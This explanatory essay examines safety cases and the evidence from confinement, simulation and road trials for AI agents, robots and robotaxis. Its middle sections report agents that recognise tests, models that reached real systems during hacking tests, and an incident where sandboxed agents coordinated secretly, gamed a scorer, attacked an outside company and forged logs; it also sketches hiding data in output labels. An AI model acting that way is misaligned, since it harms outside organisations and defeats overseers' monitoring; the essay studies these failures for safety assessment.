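- **Inability:** the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the measures that restrain it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause great harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

Isolation, like monitoring, is one form of control argument. To test a control argument, a red team looks for the best strategy the AI or its users could pursue and tries to show that it would fail. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the AI's good behaviour, but it does depend on the red team being about as inventive as whoever it is imitating. The argument also stops applying when the developer removes the restrictions, however long they have held.

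At that point the developer needs an argument from inability or trustworthiness. Good behaviour inside the sandbox is relevant to trustworthiness, but users may try harder than the testers did to make the model misbehave, or a rare input that no test included may cause a failure. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave well only during tests. Clymer and colleagues rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

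In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of their most advanced models by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

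The proposal combines containment with alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended) and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would repeatedly test their sandboxes by having models from the training run attack them. Developers would also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, which addresses the risk of corrupted evidence, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover this kind of training but not deployment.

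Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. A veto works rather like the weakest-evidence rule, since strong support from the other managers can't outweigh one manager's serious doubt. But the managers all work for the company that wants to train the model. Clymer and colleagues had recommended that regulators or companies also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. They also recommended that auditors keep checking whether the safety case still holds.

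OpenAI concluded from a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on other controls.

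### How far to trust the weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues haven't tested their proposal in the field. Their four cases include no new experimental results, and they assigned the grades themselves. Part of the rule doesn't need a field test. A claim that depends on contact force lacks support if nobody has measured that force, whether or not an accident follows. But we don't know whether two reviewers would give the same grades, or whether systems with low grades have more accidents. A regulator could find out by having reviewers grade systems independently before release and comparing the grades with later incidents.

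Someone also has to decide which evidence is necessary. Because the rule takes the minimum rating on the list, removing an item can never lower the overall rating and may raise it. In the robot arm example, a company could raise its claim from Weak to Moderate without measuring anything, by crossing contact forces, timing and attacks off the list. Singh and colleagues anticipate this, and want reviewers to derive the list from a hazard analysis and any applicable standards, and to write down whatever judgement remains. This makes the decision easier to criticise, but it may still rest with a developer who wants approval. An overcautious reviewer can make the opposite mistake and require so much evidence that no system ever qualifies, since it is nearly always possible to name one more kind that is missing.

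The rule can also produce too high a grade, because it doesn't account for how many uncertain assumptions a claim needs. If a claim needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, but the rule would give the claim the same grade as if it needed one of them. Singh and colleagues state that the grade is a ceiling, not a probability of safety, and that even a full set of Strong grades may not be enough.

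Backup protections create a different problem. OpenAI uses several layers so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. If any one layer would be enough, no single layer is necessary, and a literal reading of the rule would leave them all out. A reviewer can avoid this by treating "at least one layer works" as the necessary condition, but then has to grade that condition. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each stop nine out of ten dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one action in a hundred gets past both. If they have the same blind spots, one in ten does. We can't learn which figure is closer to the truth by testing each layer separately.

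## Whether boundaries hold in use

We have to look at what has happened in use to find out how often whole boundaries fail, and factory robots have the longest record. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, dates the country's first robot-related death to 1979, when a robot arm that fetched parts at a car plant struck and killed a worker. The arm kept working, and nobody found the victim for another half hour. Robotaxis and AI agents have much shorter records, but both had serious failures between December 2025 and July 2026.

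A safety engineer can blame almost any failure on poor upkeep rather than on confinement itself. On this view, someone left a gate open or a connection live, and the remedy is to close it. One test of this reply is whether an inspector with the boundary's specification could have found the fault beforehand. If so, the boundary was missing or wrongly set up, and the failure is weak evidence about how a proper one would have performed. If the boundary would have passed inspection and something still got through, better upkeep may not be enough.

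### Deaths and injuries inside robot cells

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot had played a part. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used a similar method on the severe-injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers mostly minor harm, since 85% of the claims involved at most seven days off work.

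| | Deaths, US, 1992–2017 | Severe-injury accidents, US, 2015–2022 | Compensation claims, Ohio, 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary robot | 34 | 54 | 937 |
| Mobile robot | 7 | 23 | 64 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| **Total** | **41** | **77** | **1,076** |

In all three studies, most cases involved stationary robots, probably because factories had far more of them. In the severe-injury reports, stationary robots mainly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot, not just a whole person.

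In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit or crushed the victim while moving under its own power. Maintenance is mentioned in 24 of the descriptions. Of these, 17 specify the work, and in 12 of those 17 the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Maintenance is mentioned for 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that, but the census began allowing longer descriptions in 2011, so part of the increase may come from better records.

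Layne doesn't count how many victims were inside the safeguarded space. Ten descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, but others may have left one out, and a mention doesn't establish which side the victim was on. His other figures allow a rough estimate. Even if all seven mobile robots were among the 32 that struck someone while moving, the other 25 were fixed in place and could only strike a person within reach. So at least 25 of the 41 victims were in the space that a fence ought to enclose, whether or not there was a fence. This fits OSHA's observation that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing or setup, when the worker may be inside the robot's working envelope.

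Experience and training did not prevent the first robot death that NIOSH investigated, in 1984. The victim had worked in die-casting for 15 years and, according to *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System*, had completed a week of robotics training three weeks before the accident. He entered the cell without shutting off the power, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety bar. In a later case, a worker was on top of a robot looking for maintenance tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle automatically.

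People entered these robots' cells, often to do the work that keeps a cell running, and none of the robots broke out. For traditional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarding and, during non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. This remedy fits most of these deaths well, since a robot without power can't start a new cycle.

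Poor upkeep is a doubtful explanation, because so many people died while doing upkeep. Clearing a jam may take less time than locking off the power, and someone tracing a fault may need to see the robot move. If a boundary makes ordinary repairs very slow, some workers will bypass it. Designers should count that as a defect in the boundary, even if the workers also broke a rule.

Cutting the power doesn't prevent every injury either. In 202 of the Ohio claims the robot had no power, and about a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts. The robot was in a cage in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, but the other 590 descriptions didn't give enough information to tell. These figures don't show how well cages work, because the study didn't count how many of Ohio's robots were caged.

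Deaths from robots are rare. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, found 27 in three decades of OSHA incident reports, compared with 4,585 workplace deaths of all kinds in 2013 alone. Layne's broader census found 41 deaths over 26 years, about 1.6 a year. Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards may have helped, but they didn't adjust for the number of robots or hours worked, so there could be other reasons for the drop. On the whole, the record supports the view that a robot cell is a good boundary while it is closed, though engineers have had more trouble making it safe to open.

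### San Francisco without traffic lights

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, has no fence around its cars but limits where and in what conditions they may drive. It also adds a procedural boundary. When the software can't determine whether to proceed, the car can stop and send a request to a remote worker.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark lights as four-way stops, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

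In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

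An example shows why the trouble could start so suddenly. Suppose 20 remote workers take 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars hardly have to wait. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them won't get an answer for another five minutes. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this, because the car does what its designers intended.

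Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is a count of stops, and one car can stop several times.) After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since heavy traffic or another driver can hold up a car for two minutes. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

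The city describes the effects in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another obstructed fire crews arriving at the burning substation, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. The city cautions that its staff don't keep records for evaluating driverless cars, and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

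Waymo's boundary was in place and set up as intended, but demand exceeded what it could handle. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. This is the engineer's reply again, and Waymo's explanation supports it. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but Waymo had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

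There had also been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests from there. This should shorten the queue, but it leaves more decisions to the car's software at the junctions where Waymo had wanted a person to check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers were catching mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure for that.

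Treating the fleet as a single system would also help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have to free them in a particular order. Remote workers who help one car at a time would find that difficult. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that regulators should control how companies use remote help. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its current rulemaking. That is hard to accept, given the ambulance. An earthquake could create the same demand with a much larger fleet on the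 road.

### A connection that should not have been there

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The tests were meant to run entirely in a simulation. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions told the models they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. The environment did have internet access. According to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that took part in the testing, not to an attempt by the models to escape.

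One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and software that another model released ended up on 15 real computers. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that the first model continued after recognising that the system was real, while a third stopped once it concluded that its target was real. One incident each is too little evidence to rank the models. But when the boundary was faulty, the extent of the harm depended partly on what the model did next, which is a reason not to rely on the boundary alone.

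Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. The incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate measures how seldom the models got into someone else's systems, but is very weak evidence of the boundary's strength. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic didn't suspend its cybersecurity tests until 23 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything.

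The engineer's reply works best here. The specification ruled out internet access, and an inspector who tried to connect to an outside address would have found the fault. Anthropic strengthened its controls on such tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted some training and reorganised to prevent further breaches. The incident shows that a company can believe for months that its sandbox has no internet connection when it does, though it doesn't show that a sandbox without a connection would have failed.

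### Twelve hundred separate sandboxes

In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment. About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes on hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Between 7 and 13 July 2026 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board that nobody had approved, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. The isolation failed both between the agents and between them and an outside company.

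For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents developed a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring program worked.

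The agents also tried to tamper with the logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes. Singh and colleagues had warned that a faulty boundary can spoil the evidence as well as let harm out. Both happened here, and the transcripts alone would have given a partly false account of what happened inside the sandboxes.

After any escape, an engineer could truthfully say that the sandbox had a weakness someone could have fixed, so saying this is no evidence that confinement works. The claim that a competent team can find the weaknesses before the agents do is more useful, because it could turn out to be false. Matching the search that these agents carried out is a much bigger job than checking for a live connection. If all 1,200 had worked for the full seven days, they would have put in 8,400 days of work, or about 23 years for a single agent. The real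 total was presumably lower, but it would still be far more time than most companies spend checking a sandbox. Defenders can also use agents to look for weaknesses, as OpenAI proposed after the incident, and they probably have to.

### Every useful output is also a channel

Even a sandbox with no weaknesses has to let some information out, or nobody could learn anything from running the system. A test has to produce at least a score, and whatever produces the score has to examine the agent's work. The scorer therefore connects the agent to the people outside, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents were trying to influence it.

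Restricting the output helps, but small outputs add up. The bank described earlier uses a model only to sort letters into complaints and other correspondence. Each label can carry one bit of information, so 10,000 labels could carry 1,250 characters of text, or about 200 words. To hide a message there, the model would have to mislabel many of the letters, and someone outside would have to know how to read it. This isn't a serious worry for a bank, but it shows that a model limited to two labels could still send out hidden information.

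The same trade-off between isolation and usefulness exists outside software. A robot cell needs an opening for castings and a way in for the person who clears jams. A robotaxi kept in its depot can't block an ambulance or carry passengers. Waymo in effect chose isolation when it suspended the service.

Isolation is most practical when the useful output is small and easy to check, such as a label on a letter. If the output is a long computer program, a reviewer may not notice what else the program does. Hacking tests are especially awkward because, to find out whether a model could break into a realistic system, testers have to give it capable tools and a realistic target, then rely on the boundary to withstand the abilities they are trying to measure. They can put less strain on the boundary by running fewer agents for less time, but then they learn less about what a large group of agents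 could do.

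## Whether physical results from inside the boundary hold outside it

Even when a boundary holds, results from inside it may not apply outside it. If a simulated arm sets down a thousand cups without breaking one, its builders still need a reason to expect the same of a real arm and a real table. Robotics researchers can test this directly by running the same software in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the results. Their simulators are much more reliable for identifying the better of two robots than for estimating how often either will fail.

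Results from simulators and test tracks can fail to hold elsewhere for different reasons. A simulator calculates its physics from numbers that people supply, some of which will be inaccurate. A test track has real physics, but its owner chooses the conditions, so the road may be dry, the lane markings fresh and the tyres nearly new.

### How a safe movement becomes unsafe

Suppose a robot lowers a cup onto a table that is 2 millimetres higher than it expects. If the simulated arm and table give way by a millimetre for each newton of force, the robot presses with 2 newtons. If the real arm and table give way by a millimetre for every 50 newtons, the same movement presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. That could break the cup or injure a finger underneath it.

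Friction determines whether a grip holds. A gripper that squeezes a mug from both sides with 5 newtons can support a weight of up to 2 × μ × 5 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5, the limit is 5 newtons, which is enough for a mug of tea weighing 3.9 newtons (about 400 grams). If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.3, the limit is 3 newtons and the mug slips, even though the robot grips it in the same way.

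Reducing sensor noise often adds delay. A simulator can give a robot the exact distance to an object, but real readings scatter around the true value. Engineers can reduce the scatter by averaging ten readings. If the sensor takes 30 readings a second, collecting ten takes a third of a second. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre.

When a robot uses a large AI model to decide what to do, the simulator commonly pauses while the model computes, so the delay has no effect on the result. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *SO-101 Bench* that his own tests do this. A robot whose model takes two seconds to respond to a rolling bottle may therefore catch it every time in simulation, but in a real kitchen the bottle would hit the floor before the robot moved.

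The effects of wear take longer to appear. A simulated robot's brakes and gripper pads stay new unless somebody programs them to wear, so a test can't show when the stopping distance will become too long. Wear also affects the real trials that researchers use to check simulators. Hickok mentions a group whose test objects wore down during the evaluation and whose camera was misaligned.

Errors in simulated contact forces matter less for cars than for robots that handle objects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, observe that road safety centres on avoiding collisions, whereas most physical tasks require contact. A simulated car that avoids collisions doesn't need an accurate model of contact with other objects, but it still needs a good model of how its tyres behave on a wet road.

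### Randomising and calibrating a simulator

Developers who don't know the friction of a real mug can train a robot on many simulated ones. In domain randomisation, they vary friction, mass, lighting and other properties at random while they train a policy, the software that turns what a robot senses into movements. If the policy learns to handle every friction coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8, the developers don't need to know which one the real mug has. But someone has to choose the range, and this one excludes an oily plate with a coefficient of 0.1. The policy may also learn to grip everything as tightly as if it were slippery, which can break fragile objects such as eggs.

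Calibration instead adjusts the simulator until it reproduces measured behaviour. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for two common research robots. The researchers took recordings of a real arm, sent the same commands to the simulated arm, and measured how far its hand strayed from the recorded path. They then used a search program to find the joint stiffness and damping that made this error smallest, repeating the search over narrower ranges. When the simulated arm replayed the movements of a successful grasp, it missed a Coke can before calibration but picked it up afterwards.

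They also calibrated what the robot saw by pasting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot, copying the surfaces of real objects onto the simulated ones, and adjusting the colours of the arm. Doing only part of this often didn't help. They suspect that a realistic drawer in an unrealistic room may confuse a policy more than a scene that is unrealistic throughout.

Li and colleagues then compared calibration with randomisation as ways to test a finished policy. They measured how closely simulated success rates followed real ones with Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Over three tasks, the average correlation was 0.92 with matched images and 0.78 when they averaged the results over randomised rooms, lighting and surfaces. When the aim is to predict performance in one particular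 room, averaging over randomised rooms gives an unfairly low score to a policy that does badly in unfamiliar ones. This result does not count against randomising during training.

### The same policies on real robots

The three tasks were picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. Li and colleagues tested most of the six policies 54 to 75 times on each task in the real world. Their study covered about 1,500 episodes, including those with the second robot.

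They also used the simulator to predict a new result. In simulation, changing the colours of the robot's arm made one policy, Octo-Base, do much worse, but affected another, RT-1-X, less. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. This is better evidence than a correlation with results they already had, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

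When Li and colleagues varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction from 0.25 to 2 in simulation, the correlation never fell below 0.95. Changes to the physics altered success rates by up to 15%, but for the can, the simulator ranked the policies equally accurately at every setting.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built more detailed simulations by scanning real scenes. A user films a room for a few minutes, and software turns the film into a three-dimensional model that looks right from any angle. The simulation can therefore include cameras on the robot's moving wrist, which SIMPLER's flat photographs don't allow. For each of six tasks, they ran every policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any task was 0.81.

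Jain and colleagues mixed simulation with reality to find out which part of the simulation caused errors. One policy's performance didn't drop when it received real images but the simulator determined how the arm moved. It fell by about 25% across three tasks when the policy received simulated images but a real arm carried out the movements. For these tasks, the simulated images were a bigger problem than the simulated physics. But all six tasks used rigid objects, and the researchers warn that soft objects and complicated contacts remain hard to simulate. Their result is therefore little evidence about a robot that folds laundry or helps someone out of bed.

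They dealt with the visual problem by giving each policy some extra training on simulated images before testing it in the simulator. This improved the correlation considerably, even though the training used different rooms and tasks. But the policy that passes the simulated test is then slightly different from the original, so a safety assessor would want to know which one the developers intend to release.

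A simulator that predicts real performance for one set of robots may not do so for the next. Hickok reports that other researchers retested SIMPLER in a study with 1,115 real trials and three simulators, and its ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with their ranking on real robots. Nearly all the policies that Jain and colleagues tried on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although some performed well on real robots and others poorly. A simulator therefore needs evidence that its results transfer to real robots, and that evidence can go out of date as policies improve.

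### Simulators that learn from video

Some researchers train a video generator, called a world model, to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each movement, instead of specifying the physics by hand. The policy chooses its next movement based on the predicted picture, and the world model then predicts the picture that follows. Nobody has to measure the friction of a mug, because the training video presumably included many mugs. But nothing guarantees that objects in the predicted video will follow the laws of physics.

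*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that an early version of its world model ranked policies correctly and reproduced the arm's movements well, but had trouble simulating realistic contact between objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind, which checked a modified video generator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, with eight versions of a policy and five tasks for a two-armed robot. The model ranked the versions accurately and predicted which changes to a scene would reduce performance most. Unfamiliar soft toys on the table made little difference, a new background made more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up made the most. For the best version of the policy, the correlation between predicted and real results across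 these changes was 0.86.

Two studies from 2026 report similar or higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* compares six policies over the same 90 sessions each. The world model generated a video from the first picture and the policy's sequence of movements, and GPT-5 judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded. *PlayWorld* describes a world model that learned from a robot's unsupervised play. It also compares how policies failed in the model and in reality, and the two matched fairly well.

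| Study | Kind of simulator | Real trials for each policy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Calibrated physics, matched images | 54 to 75 on each of three tasks | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | Physics in a scanned scene | 20 on each of six tasks | 0.90 |
| *PlayWorld* | World model | 20 | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 90 | 0.98 |

The figures in the table don't show which simulator is best, because each study used different policies and tasks. A strong correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ widely in quality.

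World models are prone to showing a robot succeeding when it would have failed. For example, the gripper closes near a cup, and in the next frame the cup is in the gripper. *PlayWorld* gives examples of such "hallucinated" successes distorting the results. When Jain and colleagues tried an openly available world model, it often hallucinated what happened during contact and clearly misranked the policies. Shortcuts in computation can also cause misranking. With only two refinement steps per prediction, some models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on a real robot, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026).

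### The right ranking with the wrong failure rate

A developer choosing between two policies needs only the ranking, which most of these studies are designed to provide. Li and colleagues say they aim for correct relative performance, not an exact reproduction of real behaviour. But a regulator deciding whether a robot may work in a hospital needs to know how often it will fail.

A perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't show how often a policy will fail in reality. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation but 45%, 40% and 35% of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is correct, but the best policy's failure rate is 55% in reality, compared with 10% in simulation.

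Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it looks at the other policies that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it and takes the largest gap in real success rate. It then averages these gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time. If the simulator swaps the top two, the gaps are 10, 10 and 0 percentage points, for a score of 0.067. If it swaps the bottom two, they are 0, 40 and 40, for a score of 0.267. The measure rightly treats the second mistake as worse, but a simulator that ranks the policies correctly scores a perfect 0 even if every success rate it predicts is wrong.

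In Hickok's study, which used a cheap 3D-printed arm, the simulator ranked five policies in the same order as real trials did, a match that would happen by chance once in 120 times. But it overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In SIMPLER, the policy Octo-Base moved one object near another in 35% of real attempts but only 4% of simulated ones.

No standard correction would fix this, because simulated success rates are sometimes too low and sometimes too high. *DREAM* (2026) reports simulated rates 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case, and the Gemini Robotics Team's world model also gave rates that were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports rates that were slightly too high. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real rates were close on three tasks. The overall correlation in *X2Real* (2026)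 was a respectable 0.74, but a robot that put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts never managed it in simulation.

More careful modelling makes simulators more accurate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, cites a two-armed robot for which careful reconstruction of the scene cut the average error from 17.5 points to 7.0. That is good progress for research, but 7 points is still a large error when the aim is to show that a robot fails less than 1% of the time. Even a one-point error matters for that aim, because if the simulator gives a success rate of 99% and the real rate is 98%, the robot fails twice as often as expected.

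The real trials are too few to measure rare failures. A robot that succeeds in all 20 attempts could still be failing about one time in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones, but the same review notes that where the correlation between the two was low, adding simulated trials did not make the estimate more precise.

Failing at a task is also different from causing harm. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says a simulator should reproduce a policy's "risk profile" as well as its ranking and success rate. In the SIMPLER study, Li and colleagues included a barely trained policy, and the operators stopped its real-world drawer test after two attempts because they thought it might damage the robot. In simulation, the same policy had an unremarkable 14% success rate. That low score correctly indicated that the policy was bad at opening drawers,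 but not that it was dangerous to run on a real robot.

Simulators are more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for showing that there is none. The Gemini Robotics Team added hazards to pictures of a table and watched what their policies did in the world model. They then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour on a real robot. This kind of result doesn't depend on a correlation between simulated and real results, because the real trial confirms it. Alt and colleagues point out that many unsafe scenarios can't ethically be reproduced in reality, and for those a simulation may be the only evidence available. If the simulation shows no problem, there may still be one that it can't represent.

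### One use in a thousand

The robots discussed so far faced roughly the same conditions in simulation and in reality. A test can also give the wrong overall answer because it omits a condition, even if it is accurate for every condition it includes.

Suppose a machine fails once in 100,000 uses under the conditions its makers tested. They didn't test one unusual condition, which makes up 0.1% of its real use, and there it fails once in 20. In a million uses, we would expect:

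| Condition | Uses | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 999,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Untested | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **about 6 in 100,000** | **60** |

The overall failure rate is six times the tested rate, and five out of six failures happen in a condition the makers never tested. Halving the failure rate in the tested conditions would lower the total only from 60 to 55. Running more of the same tests wouldn't help either, which is also true under the weakest-evidence rule that Singh and colleagues proposed. The untested condition would double the overall failure rate even if it made up only one use in 5,000.

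The makers could discover the problem by watching the machine in ordinary use, but they would need about 60,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail in the unusual condition even once. If they tested that condition deliberately, they would need only 59 trials for the same chance. But someone has to think of the condition first, which is a good reason to let people who didn't build a machine choose some of the tests.

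The calculation assumes the makers know how common the condition is. A condition that is rare in one place, such as snow, may be normal in another, so the same machine with the same software can have very different failure rates in two cities.

### How far a car has to drive

Road trials avoid most of the problems of simulators, because the cars, the weather and the other drivers are real. But serious crashes are rare, so measuring how often they happen takes an enormous amount of driving.

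Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has exactly this rate, which we can call λ, and deaths occur independently. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need a distance at which this chance is only 5%:

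e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. These distances would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are slightly better would take much longer, because the two death rates would be hard to tell apart.

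The figure also depends on the miles being alike. If the company changes the software halfway, the earlier miles are evidence about the old version. Miles driven only on sunny days provide very little evidence about driving in fog. Kalra and Paddock's calculation therefore gives a minimum for one version of the software in one mix of conditions, and a fleet could exceed it without being tested in some dangerous condition.

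Less serious crashes are easier to study because they happen more often. If a kind of crash is a hundred times as common as a death, 2.75 million crash-free miles are enough. In a peer-reviewed paper (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Waymo's researchers compared human drivers with the company's cars over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel. They matched the human figures to the places and types of road where Waymo drives. The cars had significantly fewer crashes in which anyone reported an injury, an airbag inflated, or someone appeared to have a serious injury. The biggest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions.

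This is much stronger evidence than anything from a simulator, and it counts heavily against the view that a driverless car can't be acceptable until somebody has listed everything it might meet. The authors work for Waymo, but American regulators require companies to report such crashes, so outsiders can check the counts. The figures for human drivers are less certain because they come from police reports, and people don't report every crash.

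The mileage, about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's distance, is too small to settle much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 54% chance of causing none.

The comparison is also limited to Waymo's operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are designed to work. It is good evidence of how the cars would perform in another year on the same streets, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a city with icy winters. It counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents like the one during San Francisco's power cut, when a car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes.

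### A car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

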